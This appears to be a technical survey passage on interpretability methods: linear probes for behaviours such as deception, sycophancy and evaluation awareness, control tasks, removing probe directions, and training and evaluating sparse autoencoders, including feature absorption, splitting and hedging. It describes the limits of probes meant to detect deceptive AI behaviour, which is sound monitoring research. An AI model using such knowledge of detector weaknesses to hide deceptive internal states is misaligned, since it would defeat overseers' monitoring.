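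In Bajwa and Poesio's data, a sycophantic response agrees with a false claim. About 29 per cent of the negative training examples were honest agreements, which look just like sycophantic ones. A probe that detected only agreement would give these the same score as the sycophantic examples and rank the other 71 per cent correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.86. The five probes scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on held-out examples from the training domains, so they must have detected more than agreement there. On arithmetic claims, which were not in the training data, they scored between 0.80 and 0.88. If that set has a similar share of honest agreements, agreement alone could explain nearly all of this result. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test whether the probes could distinguish sycophantic agreements from honest ones.

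Third, the layer may contain the concept in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two features is present. If the positives contain either feature equally often, and the negatives contain both or neither equally often, the two groups have the same mean, so the mean difference is zero even though the activations completely determine the label.

Fel and colleagues produced such a case in a trained image network. At a middle layer, they used LEACE to make the mean activations for land and water backgrounds equal. A new linear probe then had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a non-linear one still exceeded 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could distinguish the backgrounds again, because the network had turned the remaining differences in variation into a difference in means.

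### Five probes for the same behaviour

Bajwa and Poesio trained five types of probe on the same examples for each behaviour. Four used either the mean difference or logistic regression, with either last-token or mean pooling. The fifth was a logistic probe with attention pooling. The table gives each probe's AUROC on data that differed from the training data.

| Probe | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
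|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mean difference, all tokens | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Logistic, last token | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Logistic, all tokens | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Logistic, attention | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

No type of probe was best in every case. Averaging over tokens helped for high stakes, where the evidence is spread over a whole conversation, but hurt for sycophancy, where the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their last words. Three of the five probes had scored 1.000 on held-out examples from the deception training set, so that test could not have shown how differently they would perform on other data.

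The probes also had different effects when Bajwa and Poesio added their directions to the model's activations (steering). They scaled each direction to cover the same gap between the two groups and measured how far the model's yes-or-no judgement of an honest transcript moved towards its judgement of a deceptive one, with 1 as the full distance. At twice the group gap, adding the mean difference moved the judgement by 1.53, while adding the logistic direction moved it by only 0.13. Subtracting the logistic direction also moved the judgement towards "deceptive", by 0.37, while subtracting the mean difference moved it away. For sycophancy, the attention probe's direction steered the judgement more consistently than the mean difference did. The study covers only one model, and the mean difference had an advantage because Bajwa and Poesio used it to choose the layers for all the probes.

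Two probe vectors can look very different and still give nearly the same readings, because their differences may lie in dimensions where the activations barely vary. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied substantially in fewer than 100. The researchers weighted the cosine between two probe vectors by the covariance of the test data, which turns it into the correlation between the two probes' readings. The weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of truthfulness worked on another, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

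### Control labels and unseen combinations

A probe with thousands of weights can fit many labellings of a few thousand examples, including meaningless ones. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe of the same kind on these labels. The original probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the control probe's accuracy. If selectivity is low, according to Barez and colleagues, one cannot tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

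Selectivity, the real probe's score minus the control probe's, depends on what information the control labels preserve. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative for two measures of sentence structure because the control labels depended on word identity, which is easier to read from activations than sentence structure, so those probes may still have found real structure. On tasks whose test words never occurred in training, the control probe did worse than a constant guess, which pushed selectivity above the real probe's score.

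A control is most useful when it preserves the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will reach the right answer from a given point in its written reasoning. Such a probe might learn only that later points more often lead to right answers. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among points at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual questions. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses another control, which replaces the activations with counts of short letter sequences to show how well the text alone predicts the labels.

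None of these controls would catch the error in the triangle, because the mixed probe there fits its training labels perfectly and a probe trained on shuffled labels would do no better than chance. Random directions are an even weaker comparison. They stayed near chance in all six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which shows that the trained direction carries information about the label but doesn't show which features supply it.

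Detecting mixing requires testing the probe on combinations of concepts that the training data left out. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this test in simulations with known features. In its simplest form, the training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, and the test data contain features 1 and 3 together. In simulations with up to 500 features, linear probes classified about 83 per cent of the new combinations correctly. A non-linear method given the true representation vectors reached about 97 per cent, so the information was still in the activations.

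This test is harder to build for ordinary text, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts. A researcher can still write counterexamples to the correlations she suspects, such as the honest agreements in the sycophancy data. She can also compare probes trained on two versions of a concept, as Theodoridis and colleagues did with pedestrians and bicycles facing left or right. The cosine similarity between the two orientation probes was at most 0.20 in any model, which is consistent with the probes' poor accuracy. Their probes for whether a pedestrian was present, trained only on simulated scenes, mostly worked very well on real photographs.

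### Removing the direction

To check whether the network uses the concept, researchers often remove the probe's direction from the activations while the network runs, by subtracting each activation's component along it, and see whether the output changes. They often conclude that the network needed the concept if performance drops, and that it did not use the concept otherwise.

Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows, because removing one direction usually leaves the information in place. Suppose the activation stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If later layers use the first coordinate, performance collapses even though the information is still there. If they use the second, performance doesn't change even though the network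 depends on y.

Jiang tested this in small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After a probe's direction was removed, newly trained probes recovered the original accuracy in every case. On the bracket task, one model lost nearly a third of its accuracy when a direction was removed, even though a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. Another model lost only 0.02 per cent, although it did rely on the information. One reason for the small drop was that Jiang had rescaled the coordinates to equal variance before fitting the probe, which is a common step. Converting the probe back to the original coordinates then gives large weights to those that barely vary, so removing its direction changes the activations very little.

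Fel and colleagues show that removing a least-squares probe's direction generally leaves the label linearly readable, whereas removing the mean-difference direction makes the group means equal, so no linear probe can separate the groups by their means. This guarantee applies only to the label in the data used for the fit. In the triangle, removing the mixed probe's direction, (1, 0.693), makes the means of the two training groups equal, but feature 1 still moves the remaining coordinate by 0.57 whenever it is present.

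A stronger test repeatedly fits a linear probe and removes its direction until no new linear probe beats chance. Jiang compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing equally many random directions. In two pretrained models, the repeated removal eliminated 71 and 89 per cent of the relative task accuracy, while random removal eliminated less than 3 per cent. This is much better evidence that the networks used the information. However, the test covers only information that linear probes can detect, and if the labels mix two concepts, the removed directions may belong to both.

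## Training a sparse autoencoder without labels

An SAE uses no labels, so it avoids the problem of unbalanced ones, but something else has to determine which directions it learns. Accurate reconstruction can't do this alone, because if one dictionary rebuilds every activation, so does any other that mixes the same vectors together, provided the latent values change to match. SAEs use sparsity to choose among these dictionaries, since, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, there is no unique solution without a rule for preferring some solutions to others.

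### How sparsity can reveal directions

If every input contains exactly one feature, at varying strength, the activations lie on lines through the origin, one per feature. Anyone who plots them can read off the representation vectors without knowing what the features mean.

Suppose two features are active at a time. Inputs with features 1 and 2 fill a plane through the origin, and inputs with features 1 and 3 fill another. With enough dimensions, the two planes meet only along the line of a1, so we can identify that direction from the data even if feature 1 never occurs alone. But if feature 1 occurred only with feature 2, we could not tell a1 from the other directions in their plane.

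One question is how to find the active features when the dictionary is already known. Call the list of feature values behind an activation its code. Two codes with at most k active features each differ in at most 2k places, so an activation has only one such code if every set of 2k or fewer representation vectors is linearly independent. Almost any set of vectors meets this condition if the layer has at least 2k dimensions. The condition makes the code unique, but finding it efficiently and despite noise takes more dimensions, such as the number compressed sensing requires.

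Finding the dictionary itself also requires varied data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that if codes are unique and the data contain enough inputs for every combination of k features, only one dictionary of the right size reconstructs the data with at most k active latents per input. The data don't determine the order or lengths of its vectors. In one version of the theorem, k + 1 random inputs per combination are enough. That comes to about 665 million inputs for 1,000 features with three active, and about 10^444 for a million features with 100 active, which is far more than any text could supply.

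*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxed these conditions. Its result tolerates noise and doesn't need every combination, as long as the combinations containing a given feature share no other feature. For example, 100 features can be arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, with only the 20 rows and columns used as combinations. If the learned dictionary has ten vectors too many, the guarantee still covers 90 of the 100 features, but it requires more than 100 trillion inputs for each combination.

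These theorems give conditions under which the data determine the dictionary, but they don't establish whether SAE training will find it. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis in which the best solutions to the SAE objective matched the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

### Sparsity in the triangle

The triangle of three features in a plane shows how sparsity selects a code. Its representation vectors add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves the activation unchanged. The activation (0.5, −0.866) therefore has infinitely many codes:

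(1 + t, t, 1 + t), for any number t

If values cannot be negative, t = 0 gives both the fewest active features and the smallest total. This solution correctly has features 1 and 3 at value 1 and feature 2 absent. If negative values were allowed, t = −1 would give a sparser code, with only feature 2 active at −1. SAEs usually exclude this by allowing only non-negative latent values.

Sparsity also has to select the dictionary, and which one it selects depends on how often the features occur. The upside-down triangle −a1, −a2, −a3 also reconstructs every activation, but it uses two latents for a single feature and one for a pair. If each feature occurs independently on 5 per cent of inputs, inputs with one feature are 19 times as common as inputs with two, so the true dictionary is sparser on average. If each feature occurs on more than half of the inputs, pairs are more common and the upside-down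 dictionary is sparser.

A dictionary with six vectors, one for each corner of the hexagon, would be sparser than either because it would need only one latent to represent each non-zero activation. But three of its latents would stand for pairs of features, which is why the theorems limit the size of the dictionary. A researcher training an SAE on a language model has to guess that size.

### The training objective

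To train an SAE, a researcher runs the language model on a large body of text and records the activation of each token at one layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, rescaled the activations to an average squared length of 1 so that the same settings would work across layers. For an activation x, the value of latent i is

fi = σ(⟨ei, x⟩ + ci)

Here ei is the latent's encoder vector, ci is an offset and σ is a non-linear function. The SAE then adds up the M decoder vectors wi, weighted by these values, plus a constant vector c:

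x̂ = f1·w1 + f2·w2 + … + fM·wM + c

In the original design, σ is a ReLU, and training minimises the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fM)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which increases with latent activity. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a higher λ makes the code sparser but loses more information.

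Training works through the activations in batches, 4,096 at a time in Gemma Scope 2. After each batch, it adjusts the encoder vectors, decoder vectors and offsets slightly to reduce the loss, then rescales each decoder vector to length 1. Without the rescaling, training could lower the penalty by halving all latent values and doubling all decoder vectors, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

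### One pass or many steps

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE's encoder may be unable to compute the right codes. In the triangle, the latent for feature 1 should output 1 when feature 1 is alone, with feature 2 or with feature 3, and 0 when no feature is present. A ReLU latent that fires outputs its linear reading plus offset, which we can call r. The four activations satisfy

(0.5, 0.866) + (0.5, −0.866) = (1, 0) + (0, 0)

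and therefore

r(1 and 2) + r(1 and 3) = r(1 alone) + r(nothing)

If the first three of these values are 1, r(nothing) must also be 1, so the latent fires on an input with no features. The smallest possible maximum error is 0.25, achieved by adding 0.25 to the activation's first coordinate and applying the ReLU. This gives 1.25 for feature 1 alone, 0.75 for either pair and 0.25 for nothing.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version of this result for layers with fewer dimensions than features and at least two features active at once. In these layers, no encoder that applies one linear map and a simple non-linear function can recover all the sparse codes, even where compressed sensing can. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best sparse codes. According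 to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), it closes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

The alternative is to solve a small optimisation problem for each input. Given the dictionary, one looks for the non-negative values z1, …, zm that minimise

½‖x − (z1·a1 + … + zm·am)‖² + λ·(z1 + … + zm)

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts with all values at zero and repeats one update. It subtracts the current reconstruction from the activation, reads what remains along each representation vector, and adjusts the values:

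new zi = max(0, zi + η·⟨ai, x − reconstruction⟩ − η·λ)

Take the activation (0.5, −0.866) again, with a penalty λ of 0.05 and a step size η of 2/3. At the start nothing is explained, and the readings along the three vectors are 0.5, −1 and 0.5. The update for feature 1 is

new z1 = max(0, 0 + 2/3 × 0.5 − 2/3 × 0.05) = 0.3

Feature 3 also rises to 0.3, and feature 2 stays at 0 because its reading is negative. The reconstruction now accounts for 30 per cent of the activation, so the next readings are smaller, and the two values rise to 0.5. They then rise to 0.63 and 0.72, and continue towards 0.9. The penalty keeps them below 1, but once we know which features are active, we can drop the penalty and solve for their exact values.

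The first ISTA step is a one-pass encoder consisting of a linear map, an offset and a ReLU. It gives feature 1 a value of 0.63 when it is active alone but 0.3 when feature 3 is also active. After the last step, the values are 0.95 and 0.9. The later steps correct most of the interference because they apply the linear map only to the part of the activation that the current code doesn't reconstruct. FISTA, a faster version, takes the same kind of step but starts from a point extrapolated from the last two codes.

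Adding a hidden layer can also improve an encoder without making it a full solver. In simulations with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features, O'Neill and colleagues found that encoders with an extra hidden layer could infer known codes better than standard SAE encoders. They also produced more interpretable latents on GPT-2 activations. One can also keep a trained SAE's decoder and replace only its encoder with a per-input solver. This can't correct a wrong dictionary, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues identify wrong dictionaries as the main weakness of SAEs.

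There is also an argument for keeping the encoder simple. A language model's own layers process activations with linear maps and simple non-linear functions, so the model may be unable to use a code that takes an iterative solver to find. Shi and colleagues attribute this argument to the researchers who proposed two of the SAE designs below, but those researchers did not test it.

### What the different designs fix

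SAEs with an L1 penalty have the same kind of shortfall as the ISTA example, where 1 became 0.9. Researchers call it shrinkage. For one latent with a true value of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λ·f, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. The penalty is meant to limit how many latents fire, but it also makes the active ones fire too weakly.

JumpReLU SAEs charge for the number of active latents instead of their total activity:

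loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of active latents)

A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't depend on their size, so it gives no reason to shrink them. For a single latent with true value v, staying off adds v² to the loss and firing at full value adds λ, so firing gives the lower loss only if v exceeds √λ. The JumpReLU function likewise outputs the reading unchanged above a threshold and 0 below it, and each latent learns its own threshold. Because the number of active latents changes in jumps, ordinary gradients can't show how to adjust the thresholds, so training uses an approximation. McDougall and colleagues replaced the count with a penalty on the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target.

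A JumpReLU latent can almost solve the triangle task, which a ReLU latent cannot solve. Suppose its reading is 0.925 plus 0.1 times the first coordinate, and its threshold is 0.95. It then outputs 1.025 for feature 1 alone, 0.975 for feature 1 with either of the others, and 0 for every other combination of at most two features. But it also outputs 0.975 when feature 1 is alone at half strength, so it detects the feature without measuring its value.

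TopK SAEs keep the k largest readings for each activation and set the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly and no sparsity penalty is needed. But a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK chooses the largest readings across a whole batch, which fixes only the average number of latents per token.

Removing shrinkage may not be the main reason the newer designs reconstruct better. The Gated SAE is another design that separates whether a feature fires from how strongly it fires. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, removing shrinkage accounted for only a small part of its improvement, and most of the rest came from better feature directions.

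Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption, in which a specialised latent replaces a general one on some inputs. Ordinary sparsity rules encourage absorption because it leaves fewer latents active. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains several nested groups, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation on their own. The early latents therefore have to cover general features without relying on the specialised ones. On Gemma-2-2B, this reduced one measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity, but explained variance fell by two percentage points. On models of board games, where researchers knew the relevant features, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs.

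All these designs are trained to reconstruct the activation, so training favours the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not the language model uses them. End-to-end training instead penalises changes in the model's output when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Shi and colleagues report a case in which an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an end-to-end SAE also trained to reconstruct later activations used two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the output. However, training on the output alone produced different latents in different runs.

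Another common fault is dead latents, which output zero on every input. They receive no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so they have little chance to recover. In work on GPT-4 that Shi and colleagues cite, up to 90 per cent of latents died in large dictionaries without countermeasures. The researchers started each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector and added an auxiliary loss that trained the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the others. Only 7 per cent of latents were then dead in a dictionary of 16 million.

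### Choosing the text, layer and size

Many researchers use SAEs that others have trained, so they inherit choices about training text, layer, width and sparsity. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) followed in May. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a smaller, specialised release by an individual. The table gives their main settings for single-layer SAEs.

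| Suite | Models | Design | Latents per SAE | Active latents | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | about 16,000 to 1 million | targets from 10 to 150 | similar to the models' pretraining text, plus chats for instruction-tuned models |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | TopK | about 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | sampled from Qwen's pretraining data |
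| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | Qwen3.8-27B | TopK | 40,960 | 50 | code |

The training text matters because a feature that never occurs in it cannot get a latent, and a rare one contributes little to the loss. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison on GPT-2 using sentences in which the model had to identify who received something. SAEs trained on such sentences did almost as well as a dictionary built from labels in three tests of causal effect, while SAEs trained on general text did worse in all three. The researchers had also tuned the specialised SAEs more thoroughly, which may explain part of the difference.

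All three suites provide a separate SAE for every layer. Gemma Scope 2 covers three places in each layer, including the residual stream. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends using residual-stream SAEs from a subset of layers to study behavioural traits or directions found with supervised methods. It suggests that SAEs with about 262,000 latents, 30 to 60 of them active, are suitable for most users.

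Two measures help with choosing the width and the number of active latents: the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses, and how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. In Gemma Scope 2, wider SAEs and SAEs with more active latents did better without becoming much harder to interpret. But neither measure shows whether the decoder vectors match the model's features. In the triangle, the six-vector dictionary would reconstruct perfectly and look sparser than the true one. McDougall and colleagues note that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

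### How latents get their descriptions

Training produces numbered latents without names. Researchers usually describe a latent by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a language model to summarise what they have in common. This method can describe hundreds of thousands of latents, but the passages that activate a latent most strongly may not represent those that activate it weakly.

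A second method uses the latent's decoder vector, which is the direction the latent adds to the activation. It takes the inner product of this vector with the output vector of each word in the model's vocabulary and lists the words with the highest results. In an example from Shu and colleagues, the list for one latent included "food", "consumer" and "products", and the latent fired strongly in a passage about cooking starch. Common words often have long output vectors and can rank highly for many latents, so a refined version gives less weight to words that match many latents.

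The passages show when a latent fires, which depends on its encoder vector, while the word list shows which output words its decoder vector promotes. A latent might fire on questions, for example, but mainly promote words that begin an answer. Shu and colleagues report that output-based descriptions have shown more promise for controlling what a model writes.

To check their descriptions of latents, McDougall and colleagues gave a language model a description and a shuffled list of passages and asked it which passages made the latent fire. Latents that fired often scored slightly lower. The team had also added a penalty on frequent firing that could eliminate every latent active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

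A description can score highly by predicting when a latent fires, even if the latent doesn't match a feature of the model. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

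## Finding a labelled concept among the learned features

A researcher with labelled examples of a concept does not need automatic descriptions of the latents, because she can check directly which latents fire when the concept is present. She often finds one that seems to match the concept but misses cases that a probe detects. The pattern in the missed cases helps explain why the latent fails on them.

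### The search

A researcher runs the labelled examples through the language model, feeds the activations at one layer into the SAE's encoder, and records the value of every latent on every example. If an example has many tokens, she combines each latent's values across them, for instance by keeping the highest. She then ranks the latents by their mean value on the positives minus their mean value on the negatives.

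The ranking only gives a shortlist, because a latent that fires very strongly on a tenth of the positives can outrank one that fires weakly on all of them. She therefore turns each shortlisted latent into a classifier with a threshold and computes its precision, the share of flagged examples that contain the concept, and its recall, the share of examples with the concept that it flags. F1 combines the two:

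F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a latent fires on 700 of 1,000 texts that contain the concept and 50 of 1,000 that don't. Its precision is 0.93, its recall 0.70 and its F1 0.80. Precision depends on how common the concept is in the texts. If only 1 per cent of them contained it, the same latent would have a precision of about 0.12, because false alarms would far outnumber correct detections.

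When the best latent is chosen from tens of thousands, its score will be high partly by chance. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) therefore chose the latent and its threshold on one part of their data and computed F1 on another.

To find out whether several latents share the concept, a researcher can train a small probe on the best latent alone, then on the best two, the best three and so on, and measure how much F1 improves. Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found that the latents that contributed most to total activity were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to have near-duplicates. The best few latents may therefore be copies of one another, which is a reason to inspect them individually.

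A researcher who already has a probe can instead look for the latent whose encoder vector is most similar to the probe vector. A similar decoder vector is weaker evidence of a match. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test in which some latents never activated when a known feature was present, even though their decoder vectors matched it.

### Reading the misses

A feature's most informative errors are on examples that a probe trained on the same labels classifies correctly, because the probe's success shows that the layer contains the information. If the probe also gets an example wrong, the problem may be the labels or the choice of layer.

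| Pattern of errors | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The latent misses a few particular words or subtypes almost completely | Absorption by a more specific latent | Which other latents fire on the missed examples |
| The latent finds one coherent part of the positives, and another latent finds most of the rest | Splitting | Whether F1 jumps when the probe uses both latents |
| The latent fires weakly on a related concept, or is weaker when an unrelated one is present | Hedging, or too few active latents | A wider SAE, or one with more active latents |
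| The latent fires on the missed examples, but below the threshold | Threshold too high, or partial absorption | A lower threshold, and whether the weak cases have something in common |
| No latent does well, but the probe does | The dictionary lacks the concept or spreads it over many latents | A small probe on more latents, or a wider SAE |

These explanations can overlap, and a pattern of errors alone doesn't prove any of them. For absorption, researchers have also tested which latent the model relies on.

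### The first-letter study

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, chose a concept with unambiguous labels, the first letter of a word. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at the new word's token. For each letter, they trained a logistic probe on 80 per cent of the words and tested it on the rest. They then looked for the corresponding latents in Gemma Scope, an earlier suite of SAEs from Google DeepMind. They searched every residual-stream SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The results were nearly identical whether they chose latents by their encoder vectors or by a one-latent probe.

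No SAE matched the probes' F1. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. Average F1 was highest with roughly 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but the best number varied by letter.

One SAE at layer 3 had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", although the "starts with S" probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responded to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", activated instead. Its cosine with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's. However, it activated about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent would have.

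The researchers then tested whether the model relied on the "short" latent for spelling. When they set it to zero, the model's score for the letter S fell by more than 6 relative to the average score of the other letters. Setting any other latent to zero changed this difference by less than 0.5. When they first removed the "short" latent's component along the probe direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The latent had therefore taken over representing the word's first letter, an effect the researchers call feature absorption.

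To measure how common absorption is, *A is for Absorption* collects the words that a letter's probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents activate. For each word, it estimates the effect of setting each remaining latent to zero. A word counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the second-largest. The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of words the probe detected correctly.

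Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active latents, with average rates of up to about 35 per cent. The true rates may be higher, because the measure omits cases in which several latents absorb a feature together or the main latent still fires weakly. But Shi and colleagues note that the researchers set the thresholds by hand and did not estimate how often the measure gives false positives. The measure also stops working at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token. The rates therefore apply to one spelling task in the earlier layers, and absorption may be more or less common for concepts such as deception.

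### Why sparsity favours a silent parent

In the spelling example, "starts with S" is a parent feature and "short" is a child, because the child never occurs without the parent. Suppose their representation vectors are perpendicular, (1, 0) for the parent and (0, 1) for the child, and both features have value 1 when present. An SAE can then reconstruct the activations perfectly in two ways.

| Features present | Activation | True code: parent latent, child latent | Absorbed code: parent latent, child latent |
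|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

In the true code, the decoder vectors equal the representation vectors. In the absorbed code, the child latent has the decoder vector (0.71, 0.71), which points halfway between the two features. When it fires at 1.41, it produces (1, 1) without the parent latent. The encoder can easily compute this code because, with the encoder vector (1, −1), the parent latent is 1 when the parent is present alone and 0 when the child is also present.

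When both features are present, the absorbed code reduces total activity from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active latents from two to one. An L1 penalty favors the first reduction, and the penalty in a JumpReLU SAE favors the second. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but it can use the freed slot to reconstruct another feature. Training a probe for the parent does not favor absorption in this way. A probe with the vector (1, 0) outputs 1 whether the parent appears alone or with the child, so it correctly fires when the child is present.

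The first-letter study includes a proof for the range of codes between these two, in which the child's decoder vector contains a share δ of the parent's. Reconstruction is perfect throughout, and total activity falls steadily as δ rises. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder vectors or show that absorption is the best solution overall. With decoder vectors of length 1, total activity when both features are present is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1.

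Absorption doesn't require superposition, because the two representation vectors are perpendicular. A probe and a latent can therefore give different results for a concept even in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature.

Absorption can also be partial. In a simulation where the parent's strength varied, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when both features were at full strength, and not at all when the parent dropped to 0.75. In another, the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. With a high threshold, these weak responses would count as misses.

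### Splitting

Splitting means that a wider or sparser SAE divides a concept among several latents. In their first-letter study, Chanin and colleagues found that one layer-0 SAE had one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A probe using both latents had an F1 about 0.08 higher than a probe using only the better one, while each further latent added less than 0.01. They counted it as a split when adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

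A split like this does little harm if the researcher finds all the parts, and the finer distinction may be useful. But it isn't always evidence that the model makes the distinction. Shi and colleagues describe a simulation with two true features in 100 dimensions, where a random dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined penalty and reconstruction error than the best dictionary with two. They also cite a case in GPT-2 where an SAE spread a simple yes-or-no property over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on its own small set of prompts, with little overlap and no obvious meaning.

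### Hedging in narrow SAEs

If an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own, it can reduce its error by mixing correlated features in one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They analyse an SAE with a single latent and the same perpendicular parent and child. The parent occurs alone on 30 per cent of inputs and with the child on 10 per cent. Using the parent's vector (1, 0) for both encoder and decoder gives an expected squared error of 0.10. Adding some of the child's vector, to get (0.96, 0.29), reduces the error to 0.07, so training produces a mixed latent rather than a pure one.

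If two features occur together less often than expected by chance, the latent for one gains a negative component of the other. It then fires too weakly in the rare cases where both are present, and a researcher searching for the concept would count these cases as misses. A positive component could cause false alarms on a correlated concept.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old decoder vectors lost components along the new ones. On Gemma-2-2B, they tested widths from 128 to 65,536. Hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but it occurred at every width they tested. One new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose decoder vector lost the largest component along the new one responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

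Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their inner groups are narrow SAEs, so hedging increases. Giving the inner groups less weight in the loss improved several benchmark scores on Gemma-2-2B compared with both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs.

A mixed latent isn't necessarily a mistake. The toy models of 2022 showed that networks themselves sometimes store features that always occur together along a single direction. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE that reproduces this merger describes the network correctly, even if it doesn't match a human list of concepts.

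### Too few or too many active latents

A wide enough SAE can still mix features if its sparsity setting is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using simulated features whose true directions they knew. In a small example with five features, an average of two were active at a time. They started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from this solution and mixed correlated features.

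In a larger simulation, 11 of 50 features were active on average. An SAE with 11 active latents recovered all the features. With five active latents, every latent mixed features. With 18, the SAE also produced mixtures but still learned many of the features correctly. When both dictionaries were limited to five active latents, the mixed one had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the true one 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have favored the wrong dictionary.

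The SAE learned the correct features when the researchers started training with too many active latents and gradually reduced the number to 11, but many latents remained wrong when they started with too few and increased the number.

Nobody knows the right number of active latents in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder vectors as a guide. Latents that contain pieces of the same features overlap more, and in the simulations this average was lowest at the correct number. On Gemma-2-2B, small probes trained on latents performed best at the number chosen this way. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. However, the main simulations used perpendicular features, whereas in superposition even correct decoder vectors overlap.

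### Do different random seeds find the same latents?

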